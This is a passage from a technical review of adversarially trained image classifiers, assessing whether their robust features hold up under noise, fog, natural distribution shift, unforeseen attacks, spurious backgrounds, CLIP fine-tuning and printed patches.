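| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Source 0 | Source 1/16 | Source 1/4 | Source 1/2 | Source 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial training | 86.5 | 9.93 | 18.2 | 70.5 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
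| Random targets | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Fixed targets | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

On pictures from the robust sources, the random-target network scored more than twice chance, but some of that may come from the leak. The fixed-target network scored only 1 to 4 points above chance. Springer and colleagues treat this score as a lower bound, because any robust features the network had learned would push its score below chance. That reasoning is sound, but the effect on CIFAR-10 is small.

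The effect was larger on a low-resolution version of the nine-class ImageNet data. The fixed-target network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on pictures from robust sources, compared with a reported chance level of 11.1%. This baseline could be misleading if the classes differ in size. In Engstrom and colleagues' class list for Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes are dogs.

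The test also assumes that only robust features predict the label in the rebuilt pictures, which the extraction algorithm can't guarantee. A fragile feature that overlaps with a robust one, but isn't part of the robust pattern, could shift along with it and produce the scores in the table. The two features would still be hard to separate, so the results support entanglement in a broad sense but support the dog's-nose picture less strongly.

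Springer and colleagues also argue that robust features are more alike across networks than fragile features are. The standard classifier scored 79.9% on pictures rebuilt from a slightly robust network but 58.3% on pictures rebuilt from another standard network. However, pictures rebuilt from a standard network still tend to look like the random starting image, and the object in that image could lower the score by itself.

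Their attack experiment supports the argument more directly. They made adversarial examples, with perturbations of l2 length up to 2, on source networks with different training budgets and tested them on other architectures. When the target was a chosen wrong class, examples made on a network trained with a budget of about 1/16 worked much more often than those made on a standard network, which hardly ever worked. When any wrong class counted as success, slight robustness in the source network helped only a little.

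### How fragile parts can form a robust feature

A small example shows how entanglement could work. Suppose an image has 100 parts, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.2. An l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can use all of it on one part and change that part from +0.1 to −0.4, so each part is non-robust.

The sum of all 100 parts has an average signal of 10. To shift it as far as possible, the attacker must spread the budget evenly, which changes each part by only 0.05 and the sum by 5. Half of the signal remains, so the sum is robust. In general, the sum of n parts, each with average signal a, keeps a positive average as long as the l2 budget is below √n × a. For these 100 parts the limit is 1, and a larger budget reverses the sign of the sum's average too.

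| Parts the classifier adds up | No attack | l2 budget 0.5 | l2 budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 2% | 0% |
| 16 | 98% | 31% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 16% |

A classifier that adds up 16 parts is 98% accurate, so standard training gains little from using the other 84. This classifier responds to the same pattern as the robust one but is fragile because it uses too few of the pattern's parts. Removing the fragile parts from a dataset would also remove the robust sum. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* attributes the fragility of networks trained on robust datasets to this kind of entanglement.

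The example depends on the norm. An l-infinity attacker can change every part by the full budget at once, so the sum reverses at a budget of 0.1, the same budget that reverses each part. Springer and colleagues used l2 budgets throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether robust features resist l-infinity attacks in a similar way.

### Sparse autoencoders on robust image models

If features overlap inside a network, its individual activations may not be the best units to study. Sparse autoencoders try to separate the overlapping directions, but few researchers seem to have used them on adversarially trained image models. The main example is Gorton and Lewis's study of ResNet18, which found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct.

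Gorton and Lewis also counted how many directions were active for ordinary and attacked ImageNet pictures. In the last group of layers, the average was 126 for ordinary pictures and 351 for pictures attacked with PGD. In the earlier layers, PGD raised the count by 12% to 39%. They expected an increase if attacks exploit interference between features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activity might also need more directions to rebuild any unfamiliar activity.

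Other evidence is mixed. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, notes that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training can increase the number of features in a model. Elimadi's own experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model. After adversarial training, the model's activity could be reconstructed with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer directions were active in a task that requires choosing the right name to end a sentence.

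The robust model's mechanism for the task was not always simpler, though. To reproduce 90% of the model's behaviour, Elimadi needed 4,000 internal connections in the standard model and 1,000 in the robust one. Reproducing 70% took only 512 connections in the standard model but still took 1,000 in the robust one. So, at least in this language model, activity that is easier to rebuild is an unreliable sign of a simpler computation.

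These measurements don't show whether the directions in a robust image model are robust features in the formal sense. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi suggests using sparse autoencoders on real models as the next step to test whether adversarial training drops non-robust features. A useful test would treat each direction as a feature and measure its correlation with the label, first on ordinary photographs and then under an attack aimed at that direction. If adversarial training selects robust features, the directions that disappear should mostly be those whose correlation the attack can reverse.

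## Do adversarially trained models hold up under real-world changes to images?

Features that are robust to small perturbations could still fail in fog or on pictures from a new camera, because everyday changes are often large and some alter the image distribution.

### Outside the norm ball

The perturbations within a budget form a region around the image called a norm ball, and most everyday changes fall far outside it. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image an l2 distance of about 5.5, eleven times the usual budget of 0.5. Brightening the image by adding 0.1 to every pixel value moves it just as far.

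These two changes can affect a classifier very differently. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights have an l2 norm of 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5. The noise typically shifts it by 0.1, because the random changes mostly cancel out. But if all the weights are equal, brightening the picture shifts the score by 5.5. So a classifier that withstands the attack will usually also withstand the noise, but it may fail on the brightened picture.

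New backgrounds cause a different problem. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a green field predicts the label "cow". An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can't turn the field into a beach, so the field counts as a robust feature. But it doesn't help the model recognize a cow on a beach.

### Noise, blur and fog

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are copies of standard test sets with artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses them to study which corruptions adversarial training helps with. The paper treats an image as a sum of waves, where low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the picture and high-frequency ones describe fine detail.

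The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for a Wide ResNet, in percent. AutoAugment trains the model on images altered in a variety of ways, but they removed its brightness and contrast changes.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.26 | 87.25 | 96.93 |
| Glass blur | 56.77 | 80.17 | 76.21 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 82.75 | 78.34 |
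| Brightness | 94.93 | 87.05 | 96.35 |
| Contrast | 82.25 | 77.00 | 95.26 |
| Fog | 89.97 | 72.63 | 94.63 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.28 | 80.95 | 86.13 |

On average, corruption lowers the adversarially trained model's accuracy by about 6 points and the standard model's by 19. The adversarially trained model scores poorly on brightened images almost entirely because it is less accurate on unmodified ones, since brightening lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Fog, however, lowers its accuracy by nearly 15 points, compared with about 6 for the standard model.

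Yin and colleagues also divide a model's error on each corruption by the standard model's error and average the ratios. This measure reverses the result, with the adversarially trained model 8% worse than the standard one. The standard model makes few errors on fog and brightened images, so the adversarially trained model's extra errors there raise the average ratio a lot.

When noise added to the images contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard model had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained model did far better. Adversarial training seems to make a model ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog disturbs.

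Frequency doesn't explain everything. Training a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog reduced its accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%. One proposed explanation is that low frequencies carry so much of a natural image that a network can't easily learn to ignore them.

### Training with a smaller budget

Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget avoids most of the accuracy loss on unmodified images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several l-infinity budgets. The network trained at the usual 8/255 was 73.8% accurate on corrupted images, slightly below the standard network's 74.6%. The network trained at 1/255 was 82.7% accurate on the corrupted images.

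The table compares their best small-budget networks with other methods. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. AugMix blends several altered copies of each training image, and the version here also penalises the network when its predictions differ between copies. RLAT is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal activity as well as the pixels. All figures are percentages.

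| Training | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, unmodified | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

The standard and adversarially trained networks share an architecture and a training set, and their accuracies on unmodified images differ by less than 2 points. The gain of 8 to 9 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images must therefore come mainly from adversarial training. On ImageNet-100 the gain is at most 0.9 points, and augmentation helps much more than adversarial training on both datasets. Even with a well-chosen budget, adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions.

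Differences in budget also help explain why studies disagree. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially for fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published models without adjusting the budget. The network matters too. Their ResNet-18 gained nothing at 8/255, while the adversarially trained Wide ResNet in the Fourier study had a higher average accuracy than its standard counterpart.

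Training on the expected kind of weather still works better than training on small perturbations. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) tests traffic-sign classifiers in snow and rain. Networks trained on modelled weather kept 75% accuracy under severe corruption and consistently beat those given standard training, adversarial training or AugMix. The most consistent method across severities combined modelled weather with adversarial training, so a worst-case search can be useful when it covers the expected changes.

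### New photographs

Artificial fog is only a stand-in for the variety of real photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on unmodified pictures from new sources. Models that are more accurate on the usual test set are nearly always more accurate on the new pictures too, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. They therefore fit a curve β to the results of standard models and define

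effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − β(accuracy on usual pictures)

A model with positive effective robustness does better on the new pictures than a standard model with the same accuracy on the usual ones. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a method such as adversarial training changes a model's accuracy on the new pictures. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

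The video test picks the frame near a starting frame on which the model does worst, which makes it a natural analogue of an adversarial attack. On two video datasets, the effective robustness of adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points, meaning they held up better than their accuracy would predict. But the relative robustness of adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning they made more mistakes on average than an ordinary ResNet-50.

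On other new images, such as ObjectNet's household objects in unusual positions, adversarial training gave little or no effective robustness. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several datasets. The best examples gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points, and a network trained on 300 million extra images scored slightly below zero.

### Attacks on shifted pictures

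A model may also lose its resistance to attack when the images change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this by attacking 706 robust models on new photographs and corrupted ones, using the same kind of attack and budget as in training. They also tested the models on ordinary images with attacks not used in training.

Robust accuracy on the usual test images closely predicted robust accuracy on most kinds of shifted images. Extending these straight-line trends gave an estimate of how a model would do on the shifted images if it resisted every attack on the usual ones. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

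| Training data and norm | Average loss, shifted images | Average loss, new attacks | Predicted ceiling, shifted images | Predicted ceiling, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 18 | 18 | 66 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 42 | 71 | 35 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 27 | 22 | 43 | 52 |

The ceilings are rough guides because they assume that the trends continue well beyond today's models. On ImageNet, a 10-point gain on the usual images brings a gain of only about 1 point on foggy ones.

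The paper also says that more robust models lose more robust accuracy, which is true in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model in its main table falls from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% across both kinds of test, and the worst falls from 43.3% to 25.0%. But both keep about 57% of their robust accuracy, so the better model doesn't lose a larger share.

Extra training data raised robust accuracy under shift by more than the trend predicted. Larger networks also exceeded the trend on shifted images, but not against new attacks. Most of the advanced augmentation methods raised robust accuracy on shifted images, but by less than their results on the usual images predicted. These comparisons hold the use of adversarial training fixed, so the extra gains come from data or network design. A network that combined contrastive learning with adversarial training scored 30.1% on shifted images, compared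 with 30.2% for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

### Attacks the model has not met

Attackers can ignore norm limits and instead shift colours, bend the picture slightly or search for changes that are small according to a model of human vision. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced four new kinds of attack and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

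This finding also held in the larger comparison. On OODRobustBench, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 49.4% accurate under the familiar attack. It averaged 45.5% against attacks with a larger l-infinity budget or an l2 budget, but only 19.1% against four attacks not bounded by a norm. Across models, accuracy under the familiar attack was almost unrelated to accuracy under bending or one of the perceptual attacks, although it predicted resistance to colour changes.

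One defence trained against perceptual attacks reached 55.0% accuracy on the same four attacks, but two of the four resemble those used in its training. Its accuracy under the ordinary l-infinity attack was only 29.4%. Changing the training attack therefore seems to change which attacks a model resists as much as it widens the range.

### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct, like the field behind a cow. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on such features.

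Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number. "Core" features determine the number, and spurious features merely correlate with them. Standard training with enough data puts no weight on the spurious features. An attacker can shift the prediction by the budget times a norm of the weights:

| Attacker's norm | Norm of the weights that limits the damage |
|---|---|
| l1 | largest single weight |
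| l2 | straight-line length |
| l-infinity | sum of absolute weights |

If a background feature exactly copies a core feature, a model with weight 1 on the core feature makes the same predictions as one with weight 0.5 on each. But the second model's weights have an l2 norm of 0.71 instead of 1, so an l2 attack can shift its output 29% less. The effect of an l-infinity attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models, so splitting the weight doesn't help.

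The l-infinity result changes if the background signal is larger. When it is three times the size of the core feature, a weight of one third on the background gives the same predictions as a weight of one on the core feature, but an attacker can change the model's output only a third as much. Adversarial training then favours the background, and the model's predictions become useless if the background and core feature are no longer linked in new images.

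Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard ones on five datasets that test reliance on backgrounds or accuracy in new settings. In tests that separate objects from backgrounds, the adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds, especially those trained with an l2 budget. Their lower accuracy on ObjectNet is weaker and less direct evidence, because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, and less accurate models do worse on ObjectNet anyway.

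However, adversarial training isn't the main cause of the problem. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites research in which a model's reliance on spurious cues depended more on its training data than on its training method. The result still raises a difficulty for the common explanation of adversarial training, because the formal definition of a robust feature doesn't distinguish between a cow and the field it stands in.

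### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also be too stable, keeping its old answer when a small change alters an image's true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such changes invariance-based adversarial examples and study them in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

A small example shows how adversarial training can produce them. Suppose the true label is the sign of a first number, which is always +0.2 or −0.2 in the data. A second number, +1 or −1, always has the same sign in the data but doesn't determine the label. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip the sign of the first number but not the second, so adversarial training makes the model use only the second. If someone then changes the first number from +0.2 to −0.1, the correct answer changes but the model's doesn't. The usual measure of robust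 accuracy still counts the model's answer as correct, because it compares the answer with the original label.

Tramèr and colleagues made images of this kind that fooled leading adversarially trained models and models with certificates. The certificates were valid, but human labellers said the correct class had changed. The researchers trace the problem to "overly robust" features in standard datasets, which stay predictive under changes large enough to alter the object.

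How serious this problem is for photographs depends on whether the usual budgets are large enough to alter an object. Human tests by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that they sometimes are.

### New tasks and large pretrained encoders

Features that work poorly in new weather may still be a good starting point for learning a new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compares robust and standard ImageNet networks on 12 other classification tasks, and on finding objects and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

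This is good evidence that adversarial training can produce generally useful features, but it isn't evidence that they stay robust on the new task. In Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, further standard training removed almost all of a network's robustness.

Researchers now often start from CLIP, an encoder trained on a very large collection of images and captions. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites earlier research that attributes CLIP's reliability on new kinds of images mainly to the diversity of its training data. Robust versions of CLIP undergo adversarial training after this initial training. If adversarial training taught features that hold up better in general, a robust CLIP should do better than the original on difficult natural images.

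In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robust CLIP scored lower than ordinary CLIP in most tests on naturally difficult images, which covered classification, segmentation and answering questions about pictures. This agrees with the older ImageNet results. The models weren't matched for accuracy on ordinary images, so part of the gap may be the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

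Judging similarity is an exception. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well CLIP encoders predict which of two images people would consider closer to a third. Adversarially trained encoders clearly beat the originals, even without an attack. Their representations may therefore be closer to human judgements of similarity, although these encoders are often worse at recognising unusual pictures.

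Training CLIP to resist image attacks also doesn't protect its text input. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that adversarial training of the image encoder also works for larger versions of CLIP, against perturbations of up to 2/255. But models with only a robust image encoder had almost no accuracy once an attacker could make four or more edits to the text. Only models in which both the image and text encoders were robust resisted both kinds of attack.

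### Printed patches and clothing

Attackers can also print a pattern and put it in front of a camera. The pattern can change part of the image completely, and it must work from different angles and in different light. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests a printed patch in 540 frames filmed with a phone. The detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack. The successful defences in this test find and remove the patch, so their results provide little evidence about robust features.

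*PBCAT* (2025) uses adversarial training, including training on patch attacks, to protect a person detector. In four videos of people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing, the ordinary detector often missed the wearer, while the adversarially trained one found them in most frames. It also resisted one of these clothing attacks much better than detectors trained with earlier l-infinity methods.

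Adversarial training can evidently help against physical attacks when it includes attacks that resemble them. The video test is small, though, and its clothing came from earlier studies, so it wasn't designed to defeat this detector. *AdvScene* (2026) still describes the evaluation of physical attacks as limited.

### Can we call the features robust in the real world?

If resistance to small perturbations were the main source of real-world reliability, models that have it should handle changed images better than equally accurate models that don't. Comparing two CIFAR-10 models in OODRobustBench comes close to testing this. One combines two large networks and is 95.2% accurate on ordinary test images and 69.5% accurate under attack at 8/255. The other, a ResNet-18 from Kireev and colleagues, whose methods use much weaker attacks in training, is 94.7% accurate on ordinary images and 0.1% accurate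 under attack.

On shifted images without an attack, the first system is 79.0% accurate and the second 80.3%. The systems differ in size and training, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a 69-point advantage under attack comes with no visible advantage on new or corrupted images.

We therefore can't call a feature robust in the real world just because it survives attacks within a norm ball. We have to specify which change it survives and test it against that change. There is good evidence that adversarially trained models are robust to noise and many kinds of blur on small images. There is little evidence that they are robust to new photographs, and most of the evidence on fog and changed backgrounds suggests that they are not robust to those changes.
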